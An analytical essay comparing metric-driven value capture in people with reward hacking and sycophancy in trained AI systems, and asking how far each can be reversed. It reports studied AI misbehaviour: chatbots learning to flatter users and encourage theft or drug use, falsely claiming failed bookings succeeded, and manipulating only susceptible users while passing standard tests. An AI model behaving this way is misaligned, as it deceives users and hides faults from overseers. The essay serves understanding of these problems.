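# Can metric-driven value change be undone? People compared with trained AI systems

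## How metrics change what people and AI systems pursue

A metric is a number that stands in for something harder to measure, such as a step count for health, a test score for education, or a thumbs-up for a helpful answer. People rely on metrics because the thing they care about is usually too vague or impractical to check every day. Sometimes they start to pursue the number itself. Philosophers call one version of this, in people and groups, value capture. A related problem occurs in artificial intelligence (AI). Developers train AI systems to score well on some measure, and a system can learn to raise its score without doing what the developers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Both problems raise the practical question of how hard the change is to undo.

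The best-known example of value capture comes from *Value Capture* (2024), by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. A relative of Nguyen's took a long European holiday with two friends, John and Shelley, who both wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The relative was looking forward to museums, operas and long dinners. John and Shelley refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not reached the day's step goal. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. The step count was clear and always available, and they had no similar count for operas.

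*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on the AI case. The researchers took a chatbot that already behaved well and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with another language model playing the users. When these users asked about politics, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever opinion it could infer from the question, however extreme. When they said they wanted to steal or take drugs, it learned to encourage them, because these users rated encouragement highly. This took only a few rounds of training. Because the users were simulated, the experiment didn't measure how often real ones reward flattery, but the problem has also appeared in a real product. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains why the company withdrew a flattering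 update to its GPT-4o model. "Sycophancy" is the field's word for such flattery and undue agreement.

### Value capture in people

Nguyen's definition has three conditions:

1. A person or group has values that are rich and subtle, or that are still taking shape.
2. Their surroundings, often an institution, offer an explicit statement of some value, usually a simplified or numerical one.
3. That statement, taken over without alteration, comes to dominate their practical reasoning in that part of life.

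The last condition matters most. Nguyen doesn't object to getting values from outside, since everyone gets them from parents, friends or a religion. A friend taught Nguyen to hear what was thrilling in live jazz, and Nguyen then found other things to love in it. In value capture, the person never takes that second step and keeps the value exactly as they received it. This counts as value capture whether or not they agreed to it. Many people, for example, buy a Fitbit because they hope its step count will make them walk more.

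Metrics can also change what groups pursue. Nguyen borrows an example from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry about the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. The committee behind the index issued it with a long report explaining how crude the ranking was. Governments largely ignored the report and worked hard to climb the ranking, though a higher place brought no concrete reward.

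A ready-made value saves effort and is easy to explain to other people, so Nguyen doesn't argue that value capture is always wrong. But such a value fits the individual poorly, because an institution designs its metric to work the same way for everyone and can't adjust it to one person's temperament or circumstances.

A person can use a metric without being captured by it. Suppose someone wants to be fit, in a sense that is hard to pin down, such as feeling less clumsy after years at a laptop. They pick a step goal because it is easy to follow. A few months later they ask whether they feel better and whether their body works better, then keep the goal, add others, or drop it. Nguyen calls this the controlled use of a proxy, where a proxy is anything that stands in for the real target. Day to day, this person may behave exactly like John or Shelley, but they still check whether the step goal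 serves their real target and would give it up if it didn't.

Responding to an incentive is also different from having one's values changed by it. In *Scoring systems, games, and value capture*, a Tanner Humanities Center podcast episode about his 2026 book *The Score*, Nguyen gave the example of someone who works for money to support their art and family. That person still has "a standpoint from which to stand back" and ask whether the money is worth it. Someone who has come to care only about money has lost that standpoint.

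Law school rankings in the United States show both conditions at once. Drawing on research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, Nguyen notes that administrators had to chase a higher rank or lose applicants and donations, whatever they privately thought of the ranking. Most prospective students seemed to care about rank directly, and treated "best school" as meaning "highest-ranked school". If the rankings disappeared, the administrators could go back to pursuing what they already wanted, but some of the students would have to work out what they wanted for the first time. This is because capture can also be a shortcut for people who never settled on values of their own.

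Capture comes in two forms. In *wholesale capture*, the person's whole conception of the value changes, and so does the way they describe it. For example, someone who chose a career for the joy of it now cares only about the pay, and says so. In *application capture*, the person states the same value as before but uses the metric to judge whether they have met it. Nguyen's example is an academic who would say at any point in their career that they care about truth and understanding, but who judges their articles by citations and journal rank, and then writes more articles like the ones that scored well. Nguyen suspects that this form is just as common as wholesale capture. It is harder to detect, because a survey of the academic's values would show no change.

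People can also move from controlled use to capture without deciding to. Nguyen reports hearing from many people who started wearing a Fitbit for their health or happiness and found, years later, that they had forgotten the larger goal. These anecdotes don't show how often this happens, but they do suggest that capture can hide what a person has lost, since someone who judges their life by their step count won't easily notice what the count leaves out.

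### How training shapes an AI system

A chatbot runs on a neural network, a very large set of connected calculations. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and the weights determine how the model responds to any input. Training sets these weights automatically. In the first stage, a program feeds the network enormous amounts of text, measures how badly the network predicts what comes next, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error slightly. Repeating this a huge number of times produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but isn't yet a good assistant.

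Developers then *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on new data or rewards, and this changes the same weights again. OpenAI says it first trains the model on examples of ideal responses, then uses reinforcement learning. In this second step, the model writes several responses to a prompt, the training system rates them, and an update to the weights makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. People can't rate every response, so developers often train a second model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and use its predictions as the ratings.

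At no point does anyone write an instruction to flatter the user. A small bias in the scores is enough, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure just described.) In the idealised version of this training, the chance of each possible answer changes by a simple rule:

new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) ÷ Z

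Here β stands for how hard the training pushes towards high scores, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. In an invented example, a base model endorses a user's false belief in 20% of its answers, and every endorsing answer scores one point higher than every correcting answer. With β at 1, the share of endorsing answers rises to about 40%. With the same scores and β at 2, it reaches about 65%. If the base model never endorses the false belief, the share stays at zero under this rule, however hard the training pushes.

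The *intended goal* is what the developers want. The *proxy objective* is the measurable stand-in they train the system on. The *learned objective* is what the trained system tends to pursue, and it may match neither of the others. "Objective" here means a stable tendency in behaviour and doesn't require the system to want anything. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap with a cleaning robot. Its designers want a clean house with everything in its place, but they reward it for reducing visible clutter. The robot could earn that reward by tidying up, or by pushing things under tables and into the wrong cupboards.

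Hiding the clutter would be reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) define it more strictly in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* as training that shifts a system towards outputs with a high proxy score while making them worse by the true standard. Williams and colleagues observed a clear case in a chatbot that was supposed to book tickets with a tool that failed. The simulated users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned an error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea.

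Pursuing a proxy can reduce or increase overall value. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, gives a simple example. Suppose the value of a situation is its happiness plus its beauty, neither can fall below zero, and limited resources allow only combinations where 2^happiness + 2^beauty is at most 20. If we start with 3 of each and maximise happiness alone because beauty is hard to measure, happiness rises to about 4.25 and beauty falls to zero, so the total drops from 6 to about 4.25. If we start with 2 of each, the same policy raises the total from 4 to about 4.25. Whether a person or a machine pursues the proxy, the harm depends on the starting point and on how much of the unmeasured quantity there is to lose.

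The learned objective deserves its own name because you can't simply infer it from the proxy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) checked whether human raters prefer flattery. In three collections of human choices between chatbot answers, raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The differences were often largest where agreement was appropriate, for instance because the user was right. In one collection, however, raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. Still, most of these results fall well short of showing that people want to be flattered. The researchers point out that a model could learn to favour agreement anyway. If users are mostly right, then rewarding agreement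 with them is mostly correct, and a model may learn that agreement is rewarded in general. They offer this as an implication of their data and did not test it directly.

Some sycophancy predates training on ratings. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints (copies of a model's weights saved at particular points in training) on multiple-choice questions, using two kinds of pressure. When the prompt already contained a claim about the answer, every base model shifted towards it, and shifted further if the claim was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source. When the user objected after the model had answered ("Are you sure?"), base models largely kept their answers, while every model with later training gave way more often than its base did. "Sycophancy" therefore covers at least two tendencies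 with different origins, and reversing the later training would presumably remove only the tendency to give way to objections.

A learned objective can also be hard to detect. In another of their experiments, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the simulated users susceptible to manipulation. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from cues in the conversation and manipulated only them, treating everyone else properly. It often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Anyone hoping to correct such a system would first have to notice the problem, as would anyone hoping to correct the academic who still talks sincerely about truth.

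### Which change looks easier to undo

People seem better able to undo the change because they can decide for themselves to leave a metric, whereas an AI system seldom changes itself and usually has to be changed by someone outside it. John can take off the Fitbit. Nguyen started rock climbing by trying to move up the standard difficulty scale, was miserable, and switched to looking for elegant climbs and doing them with control. The flattering chatbot made no such change, and its developers would have to find the fault and then retrain or replace the chatbot.

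That claim is plausible, but it combines several questions: who starts the reversal, how much of the earlier state comes back, how many people or copies of a system a single correction reaches, and what makes reversal harder over time. People could do well on the first and badly on the rest. A developer who has kept an old checkpoint can restore it exactly, but John can't restore an exact copy of himself from before the Fitbit. People also can't always choose to leave a metric behind. Nguyen said in the Tanner Humanities Center interview that you can stop playing a game, but a student can't opt out of their grade point average.

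Whether metric-driven value change can be undone matters most before the metric is in place. A university planning to rank its departments and a company planning to train an AI system on user ratings both have to decide how much to check in advance and how much to fix later. If the damage is easy to undo, they can reasonably try the metric and watch what happens. If some of it is permanent, or if undoing it depends on people who no longer see a problem, they have to check before they adopt the metric.

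## What it means to reverse a change of values

John, who skipped the opera because it involved too few steps, could undo his change of values in four senses. The simplest is *exit*, in which he stops using the metric or, for an AI system, the developers stop training it on the metric. *Behavioural recovery* means that conduct goes back to what it was before the metric changed it, so John goes to operas again or the chatbot stops flattering people. *Restoration* means that the underlying values or internal state go back too. John might also regain the *capacity to revise*, which is the ability to notice that an aim is bad and change it. He could do that without returning to his original aims.

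### Cases where the four senses come apart

Suppose John throws away his Fitbit but keeps counting steps in his head and planning his evenings around the count. He has given up the tracker without recovering his earlier values. He could also recover them while still wearing the Fitbit, if he saw that he was 4,000 steps short and went to dinner anyway. A survey of former users can most easily record that they gave up a tracker, but we can infer little from that about what they now value.

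Exit usually achieves even less for a chatbot. Without his Fitbit, John still has experiences that might change his mind, but a chatbot's weights normally change only when someone trains it. If the developers stop training on thumbs-up ratings and do nothing else, the model stays as flattering as it was.

Behavior can also return to what it was while the underlying values stay changed. If developers retrain the flattering chatbot until its answers to 1,000 test questions match its old ones, the match doesn't show that the tendency to flatter has gone, because many different sets of weights can produce the same answers. The retraining may have suppressed flattery only for the kinds of question on the test. Researchers have examined this possibility in experiments on retrained models. Similarly, John might go to the opera because Shelley insists, but still spend the second act working out how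 far he'll have to walk afterwards.

Anyone who claims that values have been restored is partly predicting conduct in unchecked situations, such as when John goes on holiday alone, or when a kind of user who wasn't in the test talks to the chatbot. It would be reasonable to say that only conduct matters if the conduct were sure to stay the same in every situation, but nobody can check them all.

Loading a checkpoint saved before the chatbot was trained on ratings would restore it exactly to its earlier state. A machine that did the same for John would return his brain to its state on the day before he bought the Fitbit, two years ago. He would lose his obsession with steps, but also the Italian he learned last winter, his memories of a friend's wedding, and everything those two years taught him about step counters. Without that knowledge, he would presumably be persuaded again by the advertisement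 that persuaded him the first time.

An old checkpoint has the same drawbacks. It lacks any useful skills that later training added, and the same ratings would push it into flattery just as easily. The developers can repeat the useful training without the ratings, which John couldn't do with his two years, but they have to pay for that training again and know which part of it did the damage. The developers may learn something from the episode, but the restored model does not. A model's old values can therefore be restored exactly even if the model has no ability to revise its values itself.

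In people, that capacity depends heavily on experience. Nguyen, following the philosopher Elijah Millgram, says that people try out a goal and learn from how their lives go while they pursue it. Interest suggests that the goal suits them, while boredom or listlessness suggests that it doesn't. Nguyen's misery when he measured his climbing by the difficulty scale was feedback of this kind. He responded by finding a new aim in climbing rather than returning to what he valued before he climbed.

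Reflection alone may not be enough to reverse a change of values. The philosopher Agnes Callard (2018) points out in *The Problem of Self-Creation* that someone who asks whether one of their values is worth having will tend to use that value in answering. They can set it aside and ask whether a person with only their other values should hold it, but then the answer is about somebody else. If they conclude that they should not hold the value, they have changed their judgement about it but not yet the value itself. For example, an academic can sincerely decide that citation counts are not worth caring about and still check them every morning.

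### A simple measure of recovery

Behavioural recovery is the easiest of the four to put a number on. Pick some behaviour that the metric changed. Call its level before the metric m0, its level under the metric mc, and its level afterwards ma. Recovery is then:

R = (mc − ma) ÷ (mc − m0)

R is 0 if the behaviour has not recovered at all and 1 if it has returned to its old level. It is above 1 if the behaviour overshoots that level, and below 0 if the behaviour got worse after the attempted correction.

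In an invented example, a woman turns down 2 of every 20 invitations before she buys a step tracker and 12 of every 20 while she uses it. Six months after she stops using the tracker, she turns down 5 of every 20. Her recovery is (12 − 5) ÷ (12 − 2), or 0.7.

In another invented example, a chatbot endorses users' false beliefs in 20% of its answers at first and in 65% after training on ratings. Its developers retrain it, and the figure falls to 29%. Recovery is (65 − 29) ÷ (65 − 20), or 0.8.

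A correction may also miss many of the people or copies that need it. Let k, the reach, be the share it reaches. If the rest don't change, overall recovery is k × R. Suppose the woman was one of 200 colleagues who became similarly fixated on their steps through a workplace scheme, and a talk persuades 50 of them to quit. If those 50 recover as well as she did, k is 0.25 and overall recovery is 0.175. A weaker remedy with an R of 0.3 would do more good if it reached all 200. If the chatbot's developers can update only 60% of the copies in use because other people have downloaded the rest, overall recovery falls from 0.8 to 0.48.

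The formula doesn't work if the chosen behaviour never changed, because mc − m0 is then zero. This is a risk with hidden changes, such as application capture or the chatbot that manipulated only susceptible users, because a survey or a standard test can miss them. Some people have no m0 to return to, such as the law students who had never decided what they wanted from a school.

Even a well-chosen R doesn't measure how long the recovery lasts, what it required, or the harm already done. The woman might be turning down 12 invitations again a year later. She also can't accept the dinner invitations she already missed, and retraining a chatbot doesn't help a user who has already acted on its encouragement to steal. R is also a metric itself, so developers who retrain a model until R reaches 1 on a fixed set of questions are optimizing for a new proxy.

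Using R also means assuming that the old level was the right one. For the chatbot, that may be wrong. An R of 1 would return it to endorsing false beliefs in 20% of its answers, and its developers would surely prefer 5%. They can judge it against their intended goal instead of its past. A person has no developer with an intended goal, so it is harder to say what to judge them against instead of their past.

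### Whether the old values were worth returning to

Suppose a woman bought a step counter for her health and was soon running mainly to raise the count. Over a few years she came to love running, and she no longer wears the counter. She didn't run before she had it, ran five hours a week while she used it, and still runs five hours a week now. Her R is (5 − 5) ÷ (5 − 0), which is zero. By this calculation she hasn't recovered at all, but hardly anyone would want to undo the change. Nguyen's history is similar in that restoring his earlier values would be a loss. For two decades he avoided most exercise, which he thought of as pounding out miles on a treadmill to burn calories, but he later found long-distance running calming.

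The philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience helps explain why. In Paul's sense, a transformative experience changes what you care about and teaches you what something is like, which you could learn only by having the experience. The main example in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015) is having a first child, which may replace a parent's core preferences with very different ones. Paul adds in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019) that a person can sometimes undo an action without undoing its effect on them. The runner could stop running tomorrow, but she can't go back to not knowing what a long run is like. Her old indifference depended partly on that ignorance, so it is a poor standard for judging her now.

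The later self isn't always right. Paul imagines someone deciding whether to become a vampire. Their friends, who are already vampires, all warmly recommend it, but their testimony is suspect because the transformation may have distorted what they want. If John said he was perfectly happy with his step count, we would have the same reason to doubt him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* describes a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A young Russian socialist expects to inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will change him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Using m0 as the target always favors the young man over the rich man he becomes, and relying on present satisfaction always does the opposite. Richard Pettigrew proposes weighting and combining the preferences of a person's past,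 present and future selves. Paul objects that this treats your future self like a third party and requires comparisons between selves that may not be possible.

Callard gives the later self more authority, but only in what she calls aspiration, the work of coming to care about something you only partly grasp at the start. Someone learning to love classical music can't yet say what is good about it, and her early efforts succeed or fail by the standards of the listener she is trying to become. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard argues that learning a new value is not a way of satisfying the values you already have. If that is right, judging people by their old values would count every successful musical education as damage.

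A person can pursue a metric and still aspire to the value it stands for. *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* (Katsafanas, 2019) retells Callard's example of two students in a music class who both want good grades. One would be content to get the grade without learning to appreciate music. The other uses the grade as a proxy but keeps control of it, since she would reject any method that raised her grade without helping her appreciate music.

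The runner doesn't quite fit Callard's account, because she started out wanting fitness and then a number, and had no idea that running might be worth loving. Katsafanas's explanation suits her better. He once detested running but wanted to enjoy it, and he kept running until he did. Running became easier, so its unpleasantness stopped counting against it, and he began to notice things he liked, such as the sense of control over his fatigue. He concludes that ordinary reasons that shift over time can explain such a change, without the special kind of reason that Callard introduces. If he is right, the runner's change could be reasonable at every stage even though she never set out to make it.

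But John could tell much the same story. The walking got easier, he began to enjoy hitting his target, and now he wouldn't give it up. To separate him from the runner, we could look at how each change happened. Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that people's values are malleable and that only some changes to them are legitimate. For Ammann, legitimacy depends on how far the person directed the change and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it along the way. Someone who comes to love jazz by going to concerts because they suspect they are missing something passes this test, while someone whom a cult drugs and manipulates into loving it fails. Forcing the runner back to her old indifference would also be illegitimate, even if it restored her old values exactly.

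John is a difficult case for this test because he presumably bought the Fitbit freely and could have taken it off on any day of the holiday. For Nguyen, that doesn't rule out capture, since a freely chosen value can still fit badly. John may also fail Ammann's condition if being able to redirect a change includes noticing reasons to do so, because a man who judges his days by his step count may never see a reason to take off the wristband, even if he is free to.

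It also helps to ask what each of them would accept as a substitute. Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) describes a child who agrees to play chess in return for sweets, with extra sweets for winning. As long as the sweets are the child's only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat. MacIntyre hopes that the child will in time find reasons in chess itself, such as analytical skill and strategic imagination. *Missing the point?* (2026), an essay on MacIntyre and cheating at university, explains the underlying distinction between the *internal goods* of a practice, which people can get only by taking part in it according to its standards, and *external goods* such as money and status, which are attached to it only by circumstance. Cheating can win the external goods but not the internal ones.

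Suppose John and the runner are each offered a gadget that adds 10,000 steps to their count while they sit still. If John cares only about the count, the gadget gives him everything he wants. The runner would have no use for it, because she wants to run. Her love of running could still be bad for her. Nguyen mentions people who pursue step counts even when it hurts their knees, and someone who loves running can be just as unable to rest an injury. So we would also want to know whether she can stop when she has good reason to.

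If she can, her five hours a week are not damage and should not count as damage in R. It would be better to track the evenings she gives up each month to finish her count. Suppose there were none before the step counter, ten while she used it, and one now. Her R is then (10 − 1) ÷ (10 − 0), or 0.9. The same formula gave zero earlier, so the main task is deciding which changes needed reversing. The runner can help decide because she has regained the capacity to revise. She would have been a much less reliable judge while she was still chasing the count.

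## How people come to quit a metric

The runner can judge her step-counting years fairly because she no longer chases the count. While she chased it, the count influenced most of her decisions about running, presumably including the decision to keep counting. People in that position do quit, but it isn't obvious how.

### The puzzle

Suppose a metric has captured John as completely as it could capture anyone. Then we can argue as follows:

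1. A captured person decides what to do by asking what will raise the metric.
2. To choose to quit the metric, a person needs a reason that doesn't come from the metric.
3. So a fully captured person can't choose to quit.

Nguyen raises this problem himself in an interview for PRINT Magazine's *Design Matters*. A player adopts a game's scoring system for an evening, then asks from outside that system whether the game was any good. But once the score has become your value, Nguyen asks, "where is the place you're going to stand" to judge it?

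If "fully" captured means that every reason a person has comes from the metric, the conclusion follows, but the argument may not apply to anyone. It also can't be refuted, because anyone who quits a metric counts as not having been fully captured. Nguyen comes close to this in the same interview when he says that someone who finds their Fitbit annoying and no longer good for their health isn't value captured, because they can see that the score isn't serving their real goal.

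His published definition is looser. It requires only that the metric dominate a person's reasoning in the relevant part of life. People captured in that sense can still have other reasons to act on, so it is more useful to ask what those reasons are and whether they are enough to make someone quit the metric.

The claim that the reason for quitting must come from outside the metric also has a small exception. An academic obsessed with citations might realise that checking them takes an hour a day that she could spend writing papers for other people to cite. If she stops checking for that reason, she has achieved exit, but she values citations as much as ever.

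### Reasons that survive capture

John probably doesn't consult his step count when he votes or decides whether to lie to Shelley. His other values in those parts of his life can give him reasons to take off the Fitbit. He might do it because Shelley has had enough, or because he needs the money from selling it. But this defence weakens as the metric spreads to more of his life. John presumably started counting steps for fitness, and by the time of the holiday he was using the count to decide whether to go to dinner with his friends.

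In application capture, a person has more to help them quit the metric, because they still hold the older value and only judge it by the wrong standard. Debbie Millman, who hosts *Design Matters*, told Nguyen about learning French with the language app Duolingo. She reached the Diamond League, the app's top competitive tier, then became obsessed with staying there and looked for ways to earn points instead of ways to learn. It took her six or seven months to realise that she probably wasn't learning French any more. She could see the problem because she still wanted to learn French and could compare that aim with what she was doing.

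In *The Score* (2026), Nguyen recounts a similar story told to him by a pastor whose church had set up an internal leaderboard of monthly baptism rates. The pastor found himself caring less about his congregation's long-term spiritual development and more about giving popular sermons that would move him up the board. He described this change as a loss, so he evidently still knew what a sermon was supposed to do.

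General questions about values tend not to reveal such a conflict. With the academic who judges her work by citations, a colleague would do better to pick one of her recent articles and ask what she found out by writing it.

People can also find their reason for quitting a metric while they are still chasing it. In Derek Thompson's podcast episode *How Metrics Make Us Miserable* (2026), Nguyen says that climbing's difficulty scale led him to hard climbs, which forced him to notice the exact position of his hip or the tension in his ankle. Easy climbs had never required this. He learned that movement could be beautiful, and he later gave up chasing difficulty to pursue that beauty. He says that he could never have rewritten the goal if he hadn't followed it blindly at first.

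### Boredom and misery

Nguyen defines capture in terms of how people reason. A metric can dominate someone's decisions without controlling how those decisions make them feel, so their feelings can still count against it.

A captured person can still learn from how they fare while pursuing a goal. Millgram calls this *practical induction*. He was mostly thinking of large changes, such as a midlife career change, but Nguyen applies the idea to hobbies too. In Science Friday's *We're All Being Played By Metrics* (2026), Nguyen warns that a clear enough metric can lead people to ignore their boredom and despair and keep following it.

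Nguyen's own climbing shows how slowly this can happen. The difficulty scale suited him for about six years. Then he stopped improving, because he was busy, had reached his athletic limit and had become a parent. He became depressed but kept trying harder routes for a while. Eventually he changed what counted as success. He chose moderately hard climbs that interested him, and after his first success on a climb, he kept repeating it until he could do it smoothly.

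Other climbers helped him reach this idea. His friend Sherwood, who would repeat an ugly ascent until it felt beautiful, once saw him struggling at a new grade and told him to savour the movement. Older climbers also told him that they no longer cared about difficulty and tried to climb gracefully.

A miserable person can tell that something is wrong without knowing what. In graduate school Nguyen learned that philosophers rank their journals and departments, and he spent about five years on technical work that bored him because it suited the rankings. By the end he was considering leaving philosophy. That would have ended the misery, but he would also have given up the subject he loved. Fortunately, he had been working in spare moments on why people play games. His profession didn't take the question seriously, and he mostly hid this work from colleagues. He decided to try philosophy one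 last time and work on that question.

He couldn't adjust the rankings to suit himself as he had adjusted his climbing goals. He told Thompson that the rankings were too pervasive and powerful, so he had to ignore them completely, which meant giving up on status in the profession.

Nguyen was getting little from either metric by the time he left it. He had stopped moving up the climbing grades, and in *The Score* he recalls that everybody else hated his rankings-driven philosophy as much as he did. Millman's doubts also came after she had reached the top league and could not advance further. By contrast, Nguyen became hooked on Twitter when a few of his posts went mildly viral and his numbers soared.

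Nguyen thinks a rising score might matter because it can disguise boredom. He draws an analogy from Natasha Dow Schüll's research on video poker machines that let people play 10 or 100 games at once. A player loses most of the games and wins a few, but the wins set off so much noise and light that an overall loss feels like a success. A handful of anecdotes isn't enough to show that he is right, but if he is, the people who do best on a metric get the weakest warning that it doesn't suit them.

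### What games show about putting a goal down

People who play games take up goals and drop them all the time. In charades, you have to try to win or the game is no fun, but most people who lose go home happy. Nguyen calls this *striving play*, in which you adopt the aim of winning for a while because you enjoy the struggle. In *achievement play*, you play because you want to win. He told the Tanner Humanities Center that he learned a related distinction from his graduate adviser, Barbara Herman. When she invites friends over to play cards, the goal is to win but the purpose is to have fun.

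So someone can reason from a score for a whole evening and still be able to set it aside. This is good evidence against the view that following a score closely is enough to trap you, but it helps less with the puzzle itself, because these players never lost sight of their purpose. They were more like the person who uses a step goal while still checking whether it makes them fitter.

Not everyone can do it, either. Nguyen describes striving play as partly a learned skill. He picked it up from people who would ask after a game whether the play had been interesting, regardless of who had won. Millman said she takes the result of a game as a judgment of who she is, which makes her both a sore loser and a sore winner. Nguyen lost months to the computer game *Civilization*, and says it may be the only game he truly regrets playing.

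Most games are also easy to leave because their points are worth nothing elsewhere. According to the summary of Nguyen's interview for 99% Invisible's *The Score*, nothing happens if you quit a game, but you get fired if you quit your performance targets at work. An employee may have good reason to reject a target and still have to meet it.

### Nguyen's advice on escape

Nguyen wrote *The Score* because of an email from a student who had seen one of his lectures. Her parents had pushed her to keep a perfect grade average. She was also a competitive golfer, struggling with anorexia and obsessed with her body mass index. She told him the lecture had pulled her out of a five-year depressive spiral, because thinking of these scores as games let her ask whether she wanted to play them. Her phone background now reads, "Is this the game you really want to be playing?"

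Much of Nguyen's advice expands on that question. On *Design Matters* he suggested asking whether the activity is interesting, whether it makes you happy in the long run, and whether the system does what really matters. He also recommends working out what matters before looking at the measure, and then asking why anyone measures that particular thing. His example is screen time. He worried about his children's hours on screens until he saw that the total included both watching silly videos and making elaborate buildings in *Minecraft*. His own total once rose sharply because he was reading two translations of Kant on an iPad. He thinks parents talk about screen time largely because a device can count it automatically.

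If the metric turns out to be a bad fit, a person can rewrite the goal, as Nguyen did with climbing, or drop the metric, as he did with the rankings. If they need the metric too much to drop it, they can pursue it without putting it above everything else. For example, someone who needs subscribers in order to reach people can try to gain them and still be willing to lose some to say something worthwhile.

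This is sensible advice for anyone who already has doubts. It is less useful to someone who would answer "Is this what really matters?" by looking at the score. Callard describes this difficulty of judging a value by that same value. The phone background helps a little, because it shows the student the question when she wasn't planning to ask it.

Nguyen doesn't claim that a better attitude is enough, and he devotes the second half of *The Score* to explaining why the world makes a playful attitude to metrics so hard to sustain. His own experience supports this. A couple of years after he freed himself from the philosophy rankings, he joined Twitter, hoping to talk to people and learn from them. Soon he was searching his thoughts for anything that might spread, and he cared less whether they were true or wise. Escaping one metric hadn't protected him from the next, even though he had good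 reason to know the signs.

### Evidence that captured people may miss

All of these routes depend on the captured person noticing that something is wrong. Nguyen's lecture *Value Collapse* gives a reason to doubt that they will. Our values affect what we look at and how carefully. A very explicit value draws a sharp boundary around what matters, and we become less willing to look beyond it. It also makes the question of what matters seem settled. In his paper on value capture, Nguyen gives the example of a businessperson who thinks that only money matters and immediately dismisses anything unprofitable, such as art or philosophy.

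This would interfere with the trial and error that Millgram describes. People seldom get their aims right on the first try, so they need to be able to notice and correct their mistakes, a process the philosopher William Wimsatt calls *error metabolism*. Going to an opera would show John that he misses it, but he has stopped going because it involves too few steps. The longer he follows the step count, the fewer experiences he has that could show him he is wrong to follow it.

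The objection is most convincing for evidence that a person has to look for. People feel boredom, exhaustion and sore knees without looking for them, but they can still draw the wrong conclusion. Nguyen knew he was miserable while climbing, and for some time he responded by trying harder.

So narrowed attention probably delays quitting more often than it prevents it. The delay was half a year for Millman and about five years for both Nguyen and the student. But these are all people who eventually noticed and told somebody, so we can't infer from them how many people never notice.

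### Who stops tracking, and why

Surveys of ordinary users give a less dramatic picture. For *Beyond Abandonment to Next Steps* (2016), Epstein, Caraway and colleagues surveyed 193 people in the United States who had stopped tracking their physical activity, finances or location, interviewed 12 people at length, and then sorted the reasons people gave for stopping. The table shows how common each reason was among the 68 former activity trackers, 42 former location trackers and 56 former finance trackers who completed the survey about life after tracking.

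| Reason for stopping | Activity | Location | Finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble of collecting the data | 45.6% | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| Worry about having or sharing the data | 2.9% | 45.2% | 1.8% |
| Discomfort with what the data revealed | 5.9% | 0% | 5.4% |
| Doubts about the data's accuracy | 5.9% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Had learned enough | 11.8% | 0% | 14.3% |
| Change in life circumstances | 13.2% | 2.4% | 10.7% |

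None of these categories amounts to deciding that the metric was the wrong thing to care about. Mostly, people found tracking a hassle, felt lazy or lost interest. Some had to stop because of an injury or a high-risk pregnancy. Others were uncomfortable with the data, often because they disliked what it showed rather than because they objected to the metric. One person stopped tracking their finances because they didn't like being so aware of how little money they had.

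The people who quit most deliberately were those who had learned enough. One compared financial software to training wheels, which she had used to develop her balance and then taken off. Another started tracking to help him run five kilometres without stopping, managed it, and still ran that distance after he quit tracking. Both seem to have kept control of the metric throughout, so we can learn little from them about how someone captured by a metric escapes it.

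Some people who quit tracking their activity still judged themselves by the standard they had stopped measuring. Among former activity trackers, 16.2% had stopped because tracking was too much trouble and felt guilty about stopping, while 2.9% had stopped for the same reason and felt free. One person felt they were wasting their potential by not keeping up with tracking. Another had stopped when they fell ill and was ashamed of not having restarted. Across the study, 16 people planned to go back to tracking.

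People who had tracked their location were much more likely to feel free after quitting. A third of them had stopped because they worried about having or sharing the data, and they were glad to be rid of it. Their relief was mostly about privacy, since they didn't want friends or companies to know where they were.

One man, whom the researchers call p188, had given up two kinds of tracking with opposite results. His location app had turned visiting places into a competition to become their "mayor". He felt he needed the title at places important to him, so he spent more time and money there than necessary, and what had been fun became stressful. Quitting freed him from that. He also stopped tracking his exercise because he thought he could manage on his own, but most weeks he no longer worked out at all, and he deeply regretted giving up the tracking.

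His account of the location app is the study's closest example of a captured person rejecting a metric, since he could say what the app had made him do and why that was bad for him. He had also thought about his decision to drop activity tracking, but it turned out badly. Quitting a metric is therefore not always an improvement, even when the person has a reason for it. People can also be wrong about how their motivation will change once a metric is gone.

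Attig and Franke surveyed 159 former users of wearable activity trackers online and found that permanent abandonment was particularly related to a loss of motivation to track. People who had lost that motivation, or who thought the data inaccurate or useless, also tended to have negative attitudes towards measuring themselves. Some of them may have turned against the metric for good reasons. But these are correlations, and they would look much the same if people had got bored with their trackers and come to dislike measuring themselves only later.

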